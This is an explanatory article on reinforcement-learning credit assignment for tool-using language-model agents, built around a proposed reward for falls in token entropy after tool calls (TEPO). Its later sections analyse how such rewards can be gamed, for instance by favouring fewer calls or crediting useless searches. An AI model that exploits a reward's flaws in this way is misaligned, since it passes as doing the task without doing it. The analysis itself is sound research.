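# Entropy decreases after tool calls as a process reward for training language-model agents

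## How tool-using agents are trained, and why single steps are hard to credit

A language-model agent is a language model that can use outside programs, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, while working on a task. Developers train these agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce the text of the better ones. The score usually depends only on the final answer. In 2026 researchers began to add a bonus for individual tool calls based on token entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next word. The model receives the bonus if its entropy falls after the tool returns a result.

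### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. Given a question, it writes some reasoning and issues a tool call, which is a request to an outside program, such as a search query or a few lines of code to run. The program returns a result, which becomes part of the text the model reads, and the model continues writing. It may then call another tool or answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, treat the history as a list that grows by three items with every call: the reasoning, the tool call, and the result (the "observation"). One complete attempt, from the question to the final answer, is a rollout.

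A model might be asked how old the director of the silent film *Metropolis* was when the film premiered. It might first search for the film and learn that Fritz Lang directed it and that it premiered on 10 January 1927. It might then search for Lang and find that he was born on 5 December 1890. Lang had turned 36 five weeks before the premiere, so the model answers 36. This rollout contains two tool calls and three stretches of reasoning. Training acts only on the parts the model wrote, so the search results serve as context and the model isn't trained to produce them.

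### Outcome rewards and GRPO

An outcome reward depends only on how the rollout ends. In the simplest version, a short script assigns 1 if the answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. For a task that changes something, such as a calendar, the script checks its final state instead.

A reward of 1 means little by itself, though. On an easy question nearly every rollout earns it, and on a hard one it is a rare event worth learning from. So training needs a baseline. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets one from a second neural network, typically about as large as the model in training, which learns to predict how well a half-finished answer will turn out. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same question, scores them all, and uses the group's own average as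 the baseline. The advantage of rollout $i$, with reward $R_i$, is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in rollout $i$ receives this same number. Training makes the token more likely in that context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The full objective also has a clipping rule that limits each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that GRPO often uses many more samples per question than related algorithms, because its advantage is entirely a comparison with other rollouts for the same question. The original GRPO experiments used 64 samples per question.

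Four are enough to see how it works. Suppose the model tries the *Metropolis* question four times:

| Rollout | What the model does | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Looks up the film, then Lang's birth date | 36 | 1 | +1 |
| B | Makes the same two searches, plus one for the film's budget | 36 | 1 | +1 |
| C | Makes the same two searches, then subtracts 1890 from 1927 | 37 | 0 | −1 |
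| D | Looks up the 2001 animated film of the same name and its director | 60 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (With the sample standard deviation, they would be ±0.87.) If only one rollout in four had succeeded, it would have received +1.73 and the failures −0.58 each, so a success gets a larger advantage when it is rarer.

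### What the shared advantage gets wrong

Credit assignment means working out which steps of a rollout deserve credit or blame for its result. GRPO with an outcome reward does little of this. In rollout B, the search for the film's budget didn't contribute to the answer, yet its tokens get +1 like all the others, and the model becomes slightly more likely to look up budgets. The problem is worse in rollout C, where the same two searches that made rollout A succeed get −1 because of a later mistake in the subtraction.

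If all four rollouts had answered wrongly, each reward would equal the mean, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the question. The same would happen if all four had answered correctly. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO called DAPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout. This makes the comparisons meaningful, but the information in the discarded rollouts is still lost.

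Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *ProCredit* of how partial progress can go uncredited. A user asks an agent to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the other alarms. One attempt reads the list of alarms and declares the job done. Another moves the wake-up alarm and switches off the gym alarm but forgets the one for work. Both get a reward of zero. If every attempt in the group fails, the agent learns nothing from either. If some succeed, both of these attempts receive the same negative advantage, even though the second did most of the job.

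Over thousands of groups, though, these errors should average out. The search for Lang's birth date will appear more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones, so its credit will be positive on balance. The search for the budget will appear about equally in both, so its credit will average close to zero. Outcome rewards often work very well. Ma and colleagues used plain GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family on AppWorld, a benchmark of chores that span several apps, and its completion rate on the standard test set rose from 17.8% to 66.3%. If the errors do average out, training on more samples can make up for bad credit assignment.

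The reply holds only if the errors are noise. If failed rollouts tend to contain more or fewer tool calls than successful ones, averaging will not remove the error.

### Negative credit in 404 of 500 batches

Researchers at Hong Kong Baptist University, Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University measured such a difference in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on the DAPO-Math set of mathematics problems, with Python as the tool. Training ran for 500 batches, each with 16 problems and eight rollouts per problem. For each batch, they added up the advantages of all tokens in tool calls and divided the sum by the number of tokens the model had written. The result was positive in 96 batches and negative in 404, meaning that in those 404 the training signal on tool-call tokens discouraged, on balance, the calls the model had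 just made.

During the run, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 39% at step 200 and fell to 27% by step 500, below the 35% of a reference model without tools. The model kept using Python, with at least one call in an average of 68% of rollouts up to step 200 and 72% after it. But its code got worse, and the share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69% to 48%.

This version of GRPO counts a rollout's reward once for every turn (one uninterrupted stretch of the model's writing), so advantages sum to zero across the turns of a group, but not necessarily across its tool-call tokens. The researchers prove that, in a group with both right and wrong answers, the total credit to tool calls is negative exactly when the failed rollouts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than the successful ones. This can happen even when most of the group's answers are right. In their run, failed rollouts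 averaged 24 more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones over the first 200 steps and 122 more over the remaining 300. The failed rollouts had more in 468 of the 500 batches.

Failed rollouts contain so much code partly because of retries. When the researchers tested the model at step 500, it made another call on the next turn 89% of the time if its first call had failed, and 12% of the time if the first call had worked. It wrote a median of 2,048 more tokens after a failed first call and 107 after a successful one. Retrying is often the right choice, but if the final answer is wrong, the retry gets the same negative advantage as the bug it fixed.

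Differences in rollout length then magnify the imbalance. The training code averaged over all tokens in the batch, so a long rollout counted for more than a short one. Suppose a successful rollout has 200 tokens, 40 of them in tool calls, and a failed one has 800 tokens, 160 of them in tool calls. With advantages of +1 and −1 and equal weight for each rollout, the credit to tool calls cancels out, because tool calls make up a fifth of each rollout. Averaged over tokens, the credit is (40 − 160) / 1,000, or −0.12. When the researchers recomputed the credit to tool calls on the same 500 batches with equal weight for each rollout, it was negative in 8.2% of them, down from 80.8%.

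Most of the figure of 404 out of 500 comes from an averaging rule that a team could change. The original formula in *DeepSeekMath* divides by the length of each output, which weights all outputs equally. The figure comes from one run of one small model under a common but optional convention, so it doesn't describe outcome rewards in general. The recomputation used rollouts from a model trained under token averaging, so it cannot show how a run with equal weights would have gone.

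The researchers' remedy gives some evidence that the negative credit causes harm rather than just accompanying failure. When the average advantage of the tool-call tokens in a group is negative, they raise all of those tokens' advantages by the same amount to bring the average to zero. They also compare the rewards of rollouts with and without tools for the same question, and they keep training on tool calls from earlier correct rollouts. In a separate set of experiments, the full method raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 39.9% to 43.5%. Leaving out only the upward shift lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 3.0 points. The researchers say they have not tested how much results vary between training seeds.

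However, the shift raises the probability of the search for the budget and the search for the birth date equally. To treat them differently, someone or something has to judge each step separately.

### Process rewards and the people who labelled steps

A process reward is a reward for an individual step in a rollout. GRPO can use one with little change. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which a grader scores every step of every rollout in the group, and the scores go through the same normalization as before. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later steps, so different parts of one rollout can receive different advantages. In rollout C, a good grader would reward the two searches and mark down the subtraction.

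Scores for single steps are hard to obtain, and at first they came from people. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, and it used grade-school word problems. Annotators read a model's solution next to a reference solution and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. Qualified annotators were hard to find even for grade-school math. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed the entrance test, and the researchers later discarded the work of four of those because it disagreed too often with the others'. To stretch the budget, the researchers had annotated only problems that the model's majority vote got wrong, and they collected 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

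The step labels improved the reasoning more than the final answers. Models that learned from final-answer correctness had a final-answer error rate of 23.5%, close to the 22.3% for models that learned from worked solutions. Among solutions with a correct final answer, about 12% contained a wrong step in the best model that Uesato and colleagues trained directly on final answers, compared with under 4% in the best process-based model. An outcome reward would give full credit to one solution in their collection that concludes a leaking boat has taken on 1.6 litres of water and then gives the correct answer, 16.

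For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected step-by-step human labels on solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. After discarding roughly a quarter of the labels, they had about 800,000, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and had to pass a 30-question screening test before the main phase. A grader trained on these labels picked a correct solution from a large pool for 78.2% of test problems, and it beat a grader trained on final answers at every pool size. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to credit assignment. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning which step went wrong is much more informative than learning only that the solution is wrong. They tested the grader on choosing among finished solutions and did not use it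 to train the model that wrote them. Human labels were also expensive enough that they used the large grader to supply labels for their controlled comparisons.

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) still describes step labels as the gold standard for credit assignment, and the difficulty of obtaining them as the obstacle, because an expert must judge every step of every rollout or a formal verifier must check each inference. In reinforcement learning, the 500-batch run described above, on a 3-billion-parameter model, produced about 64,000 rollouts, not far short of the 75,000 solutions in OpenAI's whole labelled set. Another such run would produce about 64,000 new ones. Labelling them all by hand is impractical, so the labels are instead used to train a grader that replaces the human judges. The grader can become outdated as the model changes, which is why *DeepSeekMath* also tries retraining it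 during the run.

Tool calls also make single steps harder to grade. A competent reader can tell whether a line of algebra is right, but *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that the correctness of a single agent action is not clear-cut, and that graders have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. The search for the film's budget was a good query that happened not to help, whereas 1927 − 1890 = 36 would be a clear mistake. An annotator would have to read the rest of the rollout to be sure that the search didn't help.

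Li and colleagues argue that existing step rewards mostly rely on hand-written rules or structured annotations, which are hard to design for long, open-ended reasoning. They wanted a signal that any model could supply on any task. A language model already computes a probability for every possible next token each time it writes one, so its uncertainty before and after each search can be calculated from those probabilities.

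## What an entropy decrease measures, and whether it marks a useful call

Token entropy condenses the model's next-token probabilities into a single number. At position $t$ it is the Shannon entropy of the distribution,

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v),$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary and $p_t(v)$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. The entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and 0.69 if two tokens have half each. If all the tokens in a vocabulary of 150,000 were equally likely, it would be 11.9.

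Suppose the model correctly identifies Fritz Lang as the director of *Metropolis* and writes "Lang was born in" without looking him up. It gives 1890 a probability of 0.5, and 1889 and 1891 a probability of 0.25 each (treating a year as one token). The entropy at that position is 1.04 nats. With the search result in its context, the model might give 1890 a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, for an entropy of 0.11 nats. Entropy is computed from the whole distribution before a token is picked, so it would still be 1.04 nats if the model wrote 1889 without the search result.

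A single position says little about a tool call, so Li and colleagues average over a reasoning segment, the stretch of text between one tool result and the next tool call or the answer. The entropy change of the $k$-th call is the segment entropy after it minus the segment entropy before it:

$$H(r) = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t \in r} H_t, \qquad \Delta H_k = H(r_k) - H(r_{k-1}).$$

Here $r_{k-1}$ is the segment just before the call, $r_k$ is the one just after the result, and $|r|$ is the number of tokens in a segment. If $\Delta H_k$ is negative, the call is an entropy-reducing call. With invented numbers and very short segments, the search for Lang's birth date might look like this:

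| Segment | Entropy at each word | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search: "I need Lang's birth date" | 1.10, 0.50, 0.30, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.40 |
| After the result: "He was born in 1890" | 0.80, 0.30, 0.05, 0.04, 0.11 | 0.26 |

The entropy change is −0.14 nats. But most of the entropy in the second segment comes from its first word, where the model could just as well have written "Lang" or "So". If the entropy there had been 2.00 instead of 0.80, the average would have been 0.50 and the change +0.10, even though the model would be just as sure of 1890.

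### The argument for the signal

Why should a fall in this average have anything to do with the quality of a search? The reasoning has three premises:

1. A useful tool call returns information that bears on the question.
2. Such information makes the model less uncertain about the answer.
3. When the model is less uncertain about the answer, the text it writes next has lower token entropy.

Li and colleagues also draw an analogy with cognitive load theory, which describes how people learn. In their analogy, a good tool call spares the model unnecessary processing, while a poor one gives it irrelevant material to process.

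If all three premises hold, entropy falls after a useful call. A trainer needs the converse, that a call was useful if entropy fell after it, but this doesn't follow from the premises. Entropy may also fall after useless calls, and if it often does, rewarding the decrease will reward many useless calls.

Reasonable evidence suggests that relevant information raises a model's confidence, though not always. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) compared answers written with and without relevant documents, for three models on four question sets, using only questions that the model got right both ways. It measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. Confidence was significantly higher with the documents in seven of the twelve combinations of model and question set. It was lower in four others, with a t-statistic of −2.85 for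 a Llama model on one of the sets. The models could already answer these questions without the documents, so there was less uncertainty to remove than on harder questions. The measure also averages over every token in the answer, so a decrease may reflect a change of wording.

Irrelevant material often makes models less certain instead, which supports the case for using the signal. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark for uncertainty in models that read retrieved documents, added ten random documents to the ten returned by a search. On two of three tasks, most systems became less accurate and less certain. On the third, which the underlying model already did well without help, the extra documents made no difference.

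### What else moves token entropy

Using token entropy to measure uncertainty about the answer is harder to defend, because most tokens in a piece of reasoning contain no part of the answer. Their entropy depends on what kind of token comes next.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote while working on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Entropy was below 0.01 nats for about half of the tokens and above 0.672 nats for only a fifth. The tokens with the lowest average entropy were word endings, fragments of code and pieces of formulas, which the preceding text largely determines. Those with the highest were connectives such as "wait", "however" and "thus", and words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose".

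Segment entropy therefore depends largely on how many connectives a segment contains and how much code or algebra. Li and colleagues report average changes of around 0.025 nats per token, which is 2.5 nats over a segment of 100 tokens. Replacing four nearly certain tokens with four at Wang and colleagues' 0.672 mark would change the total by that much. A model that switches from weighing options in prose to substituting numbers into a formula will show a fall of this size or more, whatever the tool returned.

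High entropy at a connective still reflects real uncertainty. Wang and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, separately for high-entropy positions and for the rest. Lowering the temperature at the high-entropy positions reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. They call these positions forks, because the reasoning can go several ways from there. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about what to try next, and entropy can be high because several methods are possible, even when the answer is hardly in doubt.

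Copying also lowers entropy. *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty* (2020) studied PEGASUS and BART, two models that summarize news articles. On one standard set of articles, most low-entropy steps produced word pairs that occurred in the article, while new word pairs tended to come with high entropy. Those are old models built for a different job, but an agent that restates a search result does much the same thing. In the *Metropolis* example, the rollout that looks up the 2001 animated film can copy its director's name from the page as easily as another rollout copies Lang's. Copying is sometimes a sign of a good result, because models can quote what they find relevant, but a model that has mistaken the wrong page for the right one will quote that page too.

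How entropy varies with the number of tool calls can also depend on the software around the model. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same models inside several harnesses, the programs that handle prompts, tool calls and results. They grouped attempts on a set of picture-based questions by the number of tool calls. For Google's Gemma-4-31B under the OpenClaw harness, mean entropy was highest in attempts with one call and lower in those with more, for both right and wrong answers. Under OpenCode, the entropy of wrong attempts rose with the number of calls to a peak near four.

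Absolute entropy values also depend on how researchers compute them. Zhou and colleagues used only the most likely candidates at each position and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. Others use the full vocabulary, and some formulas include the sampling temperature. For the distribution of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 above, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy from 1.04 to 0.87 nats without changing the model. Entropy levels from different studies are therefore not comparable, though differences measured within one study are usually safe to interpret.

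Separating the tokens by kind before averaging can partly fix this. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) uses fixed word lists to sort tokens into formatting, computation, strategy and everything else, and reports entropy for one kind at a time. Li and colleagues instead give every position in a segment the same weight.

### Uncertainty about wording and uncertainty about meaning

Token probabilities count "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as three alternatives, although they all give the same answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure that counts them as one.

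Their method samples several complete answers to the same question. A language model then checks pairs of answers, and puts two in the same cluster if each implies the other, given the question. The probability of a cluster $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it, and semantic entropy is the entropy over clusters:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x),$$

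where $x$ is the question and $s$ is a sampled answer. A simpler version uses the share of samples in each cluster as its probability. Suppose the model answers the *Metropolis* question ten times in ten different wordings, eight of which mean 36 and two 37. Counting wordings, the entropy is 2.30 nats, the highest possible for ten samples. Counting meanings, it is 0.50.

Farquhar and colleagues tested how well various measures predicted a model's mistakes, over 30 combinations of models and question sets. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5, an entropy computed from token probabilities without clustering answers by meaning reached 0.691, and semantic entropy reached 0.790. The token-based measure therefore contains some information about correctness, but it does worse partly because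 it doesn't separate differences in wording from differences in meaning. Semantic entropy is also low when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, so it misses those mistakes.

The clustering is also imperfect. When a model was asked what date the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date, and the method treated these as different meanings. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found that such failures are common. When they changed only the key fact in correct answers, a general-purpose text encoder still gave the original and changed versions an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1. The entailment models that usually do the clustering made the opposite mistake, giving 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed mainly in length, such as "It is Paris"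 and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris". An encoder trained to recognize the same fact raised the average AUROC to 0.76, from 0.68 for the strongest existing method.

Rewarding a fall in semantic entropy instead would probably take too much computation. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question. For an agent, a trainer would have to stop each rollout before the first call and after every result, and sample ten answers each time. With eight rollouts of four calls each, that comes to 400 extra answers for every training question, plus the comparisons between them. Token entropy needs no extra samples. Hoche and colleagues also offer an improvement that takes less computation and works on a single answer. They weight each token by how much it bears on the question, so that "Paris" counts for more than "indeed". This made token-level estimates better at predicting mistakes,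 and a trainer could in principle weight a reasoning segment the same way.

### The pilot experiment

Li and colleagues tested whether entropy changes still track the usefulness of tool calls despite all this before they built a reward on them. They fine-tuned two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1, on examples of tool use. The models then worked through questions in three domains: competition mathematics with Python, questions that require combining facts from several encyclopedia articles, and "deep search" tasks that need many rounds of searching. Each model went through the questions five times.

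For every tool call, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, served as the judge. It gave a score of 1 if the result helped the reasoning along. It gave 0 if the call failed, the query was unreasonable or the result was irrelevant, unhelpful or incorrect. These are the average entropy changes, in thousandths of a nat:

| Model | Domain | Useful calls | Poor calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | −37.27 | +17.81 |
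| | Search | −14.48 | +37.90 |
| | Deep search | −23.07 | +2.72 |
| | *Average* | −24.94 | +19.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | −41.03 | −0.96 |
| | Search | +1.38 | +32.95 |
| | Deep search | −30.29 | +2.08 |
| | *Average* | −23.64 | +11.35 |

(The three Llama values for useful calls average −23.31, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.)

Useful calls have the lower average in all six comparisons, which cover two model families and two kinds of tool. The differences range from 0.026 to 0.055 nats. This is the best available evidence for the signal, and the pattern is probably not due to chance.

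The pilot is weaker evidence for the rule that a negative change marks a useful call. Llama's useful searches raised entropy very slightly on average, and its poor calls in mathematics lowered it slightly. In both cases, useful calls still had lower values than poor ones, but zero did not separate the two averages. Li and colleagues also broke down the deep-search results by benchmark for the fine-tuned Qwen model. Poor calls lowered entropy on average on two of the three benchmarks, by 18.22 thousandths on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and by 5.90 thousandths on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. Weighting the three benchmarks equally gives an average of −2.60 thousandths for poor calls, whereas the pilot's figure for the same model and domain is +2.72. The calls may be weighted differently in the two tables, and the average for poor calls is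 close enough to zero that such a difference could change its sign.

The size of a fall doesn't separate useful calls from poor ones very well either. Li and colleagues took the calls that lowered entropy and computed each fall relative to the entropy before the call. For Qwen, the average relative fall was only about 16% larger after useful calls than after poor ones, and for Llama about 7%. In mathematics, Llama's relative falls were larger after poor calls than after useful ones.

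Another problem is that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was given the same text that Li and colleagues used to compute the entropy after the call. Its listed inputs were the question, the text before the call, the query, the result, and the model's continuation after the result. If the model continues confidently, its token entropy is likely to be low, and the judge may be more likely to rate the call as helpful. Some of the association could then come from the continuation's tone affecting the judge's ratings. The listed inputs don't include the correct answer, so the judge had no sure way to tell justified confidence from unjustified confidence. Including the continuation is reasonable, because it is hard to tell whether a result advanced the reasoning without seeing the reasoning. But scoring the calls again without it would be simple and would show how much of the gap remains.

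### Averages and single calls

A process reward scores each call separately, and an average doesn't show how often the sign of the entropy change is right. Suppose that of 100 useful calls, 40 lower entropy by 0.20 nats and 60 raise it by 0.09. The average change is −0.026, close to the pilot's average, yet the sign is wrong for 60 of the calls. Li and colleagues report neither the spread of the changes nor the share of useful calls that lower entropy, so that share could be far above 40% or not much above it.

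A related measurement gives some reason to doubt that an entropy decrease marks a useful call. In *InfoDensity*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied mathematical solutions in which human annotators had marked the first wrong step. For five language models, they computed the average token entropy of each step and its change from the previous step. The changes were distributed almost identically for correct steps and first errors. Their means differed by at most 0.12 standard deviations, and as a test for correct steps the change had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Averages over whole solutions did show a clear difference, with entropy declining over the course of correct solutions and ending lower than in incorrect ones.

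Those steps were reasoning without tools. The signal may well be stronger at a tool call, because a tool result adds new information in a way that a line of algebra doesn't. Still, Wei and colleagues used nearly the same quantity, the difference in average token entropy between adjacent stretches of text, and found that it could show a real trend across a solution while being almost useless for a single step.

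How reliably an entropy decrease marks a useful call also depends on how common useful calls are. In the deep-search runs of the fine-tuned Qwen model, the judge scored 2,122 calls as useful (14%) and 13,002 as poor. If entropy fell after 75% of the useful calls and 45% of the poor ones, which is a generous assumption, it would fall after about 1,590 useful calls and 5,850 poor ones. Useful calls would then make up 21% of the calls that earned a bonus, compared with 14% of all calls, but nearly four in five bonuses would still go to poor calls.

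### Why entropy also rises after a tool call

An earlier measurement seems to directly contradict the pilot. In *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025) tracked token entropy in agents that used a search engine or Python, and found that it rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool result. Their method, ARPO, starts extra rollouts at these points. Search results raised entropy more than Python output did. Dong and colleagues say this is because a search returns text unlike the model's own reasoning, while Python usually returns a definite number.

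Both findings can be true because they concern different windows and baselines. ARPO compares entropy over a fixed number of tokens right after the result with entropy over the first tokens of the whole rollout. Li and colleagues compare entropy over everything up to the next call with entropy over the segment just before the call. Suppose the model writes 200 tokens after a search result. The first 30 have an average entropy of 0.80 nats while the model interprets the result, and the remaining 170 average 0.25. The average for the whole segment is 0.33. If the segment before the call averaged 0.36, the entropy change is about −0.03, close to the pilot's figure for useful calls, although entropy more than doubled immediately after the result.

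Measurements by Zhou and colleagues are consistent with this. They plotted entropy against position after a tool result for two recent open models answering mathematics and science questions. Entropy often fell as the text went on, both in attempts that ended in a wrong answer and in those that ended in a right one.

The sign of the entropy change depends partly on how much the model writes between calls, which has no fixed relation to what the call contributed. With the numbers above, the change is negative only if the model writes more than 150 tokens before its next call. If it writes only 60, the opening burst makes up half the segment, and the change is +0.17. A search would therefore count as a poor call if its result immediately suggested the next search, and as a good one if the model rambled for a while afterwards.

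The choice of baseline matters just as much. In a follow-up to ARPO, *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization*, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that 56.5% of high-entropy tool-call turns were consecutive, with up to six in a row, and the rest were isolated. Every turn in such a run counts as a rise when compared with the start of the rollout, but only the first has to when each turn is compared with the one before. The later turns could show slight increases or decreases, so an agent that is lost for six searches in a row might earn credit for two or three of them.

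### Progress, errors and ordinary turns

The pilot relied on a judge that read the continuation, so the model's tone could have influenced its verdicts. Ma and colleagues partly address this problem. Their agents carry out chores in AppWorld, where automatic checks, based only on the state of the apps, can establish after every turn whether the task has moved forward. ProCredit, the training method built on these checks, rewards that progress directly.

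Ma and colleagues sorted turns by the result of the tool call. A turn was an error turn if the tool reported an error, a progress turn if more checks passed than before, and an ordinary turn if nothing changed. They computed the full-vocabulary entropy of the next 120 tokens the model wrote, and compared turns within the same rollout so that a rollout with high entropy throughout could not distort the comparison. They tested three Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, each before and after training.

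Errors had a large, early effect on entropy. Before training on these tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model's entropy over the first 20 tokens was 0.235 nats higher after an error than after an ordinary turn. The effect of progress was much smaller and appeared later. Before training, the 35-billion-parameter model's entropy over tokens 21 to 60 was 0.029 nats lower after progress than after an ordinary turn, with a standard deviation of 0.022 across three seeds. This difference is in the same direction as in the pilot, but it is barely distinguishable from zero.

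Training made the difference clearer, depending on the method. These are the gaps between progress and ordinary turns over tokens 21 to 60, in nats:

| Model size | Trained with plain GRPO | Trained with ProCredit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | −0.025 ± 0.019 | −0.093 ± 0.014 |
| 9 billion | −0.037 ± 0.041 | −0.062 ± 0.011 |

The 35-billion-parameter model reached −0.080 with ProCredit. So entropy tracks progress best in models already trained with a direct reward for progress, which limits its usefulness as a substitute for such a reward.

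The effect appeared at different token positions depending on the kind of turn and the size of the model. After training with ProCredit, the 9-billion-parameter model's entropy was initially higher after errors than after ordinary turns, but the gap was gone by tokens 61 to 120. With plain GRPO, the gap over those last 60 tokens was still +0.065. An average over a whole segment combines these stretches, so it depends on which one takes up most of the segment.

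The large effect of errors also suggests that the pilot's entropy changes may partly reflect failed calls rather than how useful the results were. Li and colleagues' judge gave zeros to both failed and irrelevant calls. If failed calls raise entropy by ten times as much as a good result lowers it, they could account for much of the average entropy increase among poor calls, especially in mathematics, where code often crashes. A one-line script can detect a crash without measuring entropy. In a separate analysis of searches on GAIA, Li and colleagues found that most poor calls returned irrelevant results rather than failing, so crashes are unlikely to explain the findings for search. The judge recorded its reason for each zero, so splitting the entropy changes by reason would show how much of the increase came from failed calls.

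An ordinary turn in AppWorld can also contain a useful call. An agent has to read the list of alarms before changing any of them, but reading the list makes no check pass, so the turn counts as ordinary. Nearly every call a search agent makes is like this, bringing in information without changing anything. Ma and colleagues' measurements show that entropy responds to errors and, more weakly, to completed steps, but they cannot show whether entropy distinguishes the search for Lang's birth date from the search for the film's budget.

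## How the decrease is turned into a reward

Li and colleagues built two rewards, TEPO-sparse and TEPO-dense, on the sign of the entropy change. An unrelated method presented at the same conference, ACL 2026, has the same acronym. Both rewards start from the F1 score, which measures how well the final answer matches the reference answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. If the reference is "Lang" and the model answers "Fritz Lang", the shares are 1/2 and 1, and F1 is 0.67. For a one-word answer such as 36, F1 is either 1 or 0.

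Neither reward depends on how far entropy falls, so a fall of 0.001 nats counts as much as one of 0.1. This loses little information, because the relative falls in the pilot were only slightly larger after useful calls than after poor ones.

### TEPO-sparse

TEPO-sparse gives each rollout a single reward. If rollout $i$ contains $n_i$ tool calls and entropy fell after $m_i$ of them, the reward is

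$$R_i = \mathrm{F1}_i \cdot \frac{m_i}{n_i}.$$

The rest is ordinary GRPO, with one advantage for all the tokens in a rollout. Suppose that in the four attempts at the *Metropolis* question, entropy falls after every search except the one for the film's budget:

| Rollout | F1 | Entropy-reducing calls | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with plain GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | +1.35 | +1 |
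| B | 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | +0.58 | +1 |
| C | 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 | −0.96 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 | −0.96 | −1 |

Rollout B now gets less credit than rollout A, as it should. But the lower advantage applies to all of B's tokens, including those in its two useful searches.

Multiplying by the share can also erase the reward for a correct answer. If a rollout makes only one search and entropy rises after it, a correct answer gets a reward of zero, the same as a wrong one.

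Li and colleagues note that a model can raise the share $m/n$ by making more entropy-reducing calls or by making fewer calls in total. The formula itself favours short rollouts. If every call so far has lowered entropy, the share is 1, and another call can only maintain or reduce it. Suppose the first call lowered entropy and a second has a 60% chance of doing so. The expected share after the second call is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so that call raises the expected reward only if it makes a correct answer more than 1.25 times as likely. A search that raises the chance of a correct answer from 65% to 80% makes it only about 1.23 times as likely, so it would slightly lower the expected reward.

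For a rollout with no calls, the share is 0/0, so the trainer has to choose a value. If such a rollout simply gets its F1 score, the reward favors fewer calls even more strongly. A first search that raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%, with the same 60% chance of lowering entropy, would then reduce the expected reward from 0.50 to 0.48. If the rollout gets zero, the model should learn to make at least one call every time. The trained model averaged 0.29 calls per question on Humanity's Last Exam, so it made none in at least 71% of its attempts. This suggests that rollouts without calls did not get zero.

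### TEPO-dense

TEPO-dense gives every call its own reward. For call $k$ in rollout $i$, it is

$$R_{i,k} = \mathrm{F1}_i \cdot \bigl(1 + \alpha\, b_{i,k}\bigr), \qquad b_{i,k} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta H_{i,k} < 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The trainer then pools the calls from all rollouts for the same question, subtracts the mean of their rewards and divides by the standard deviation. The resulting advantage goes to the reasoning segment just before the call, where the model decided what to look up.

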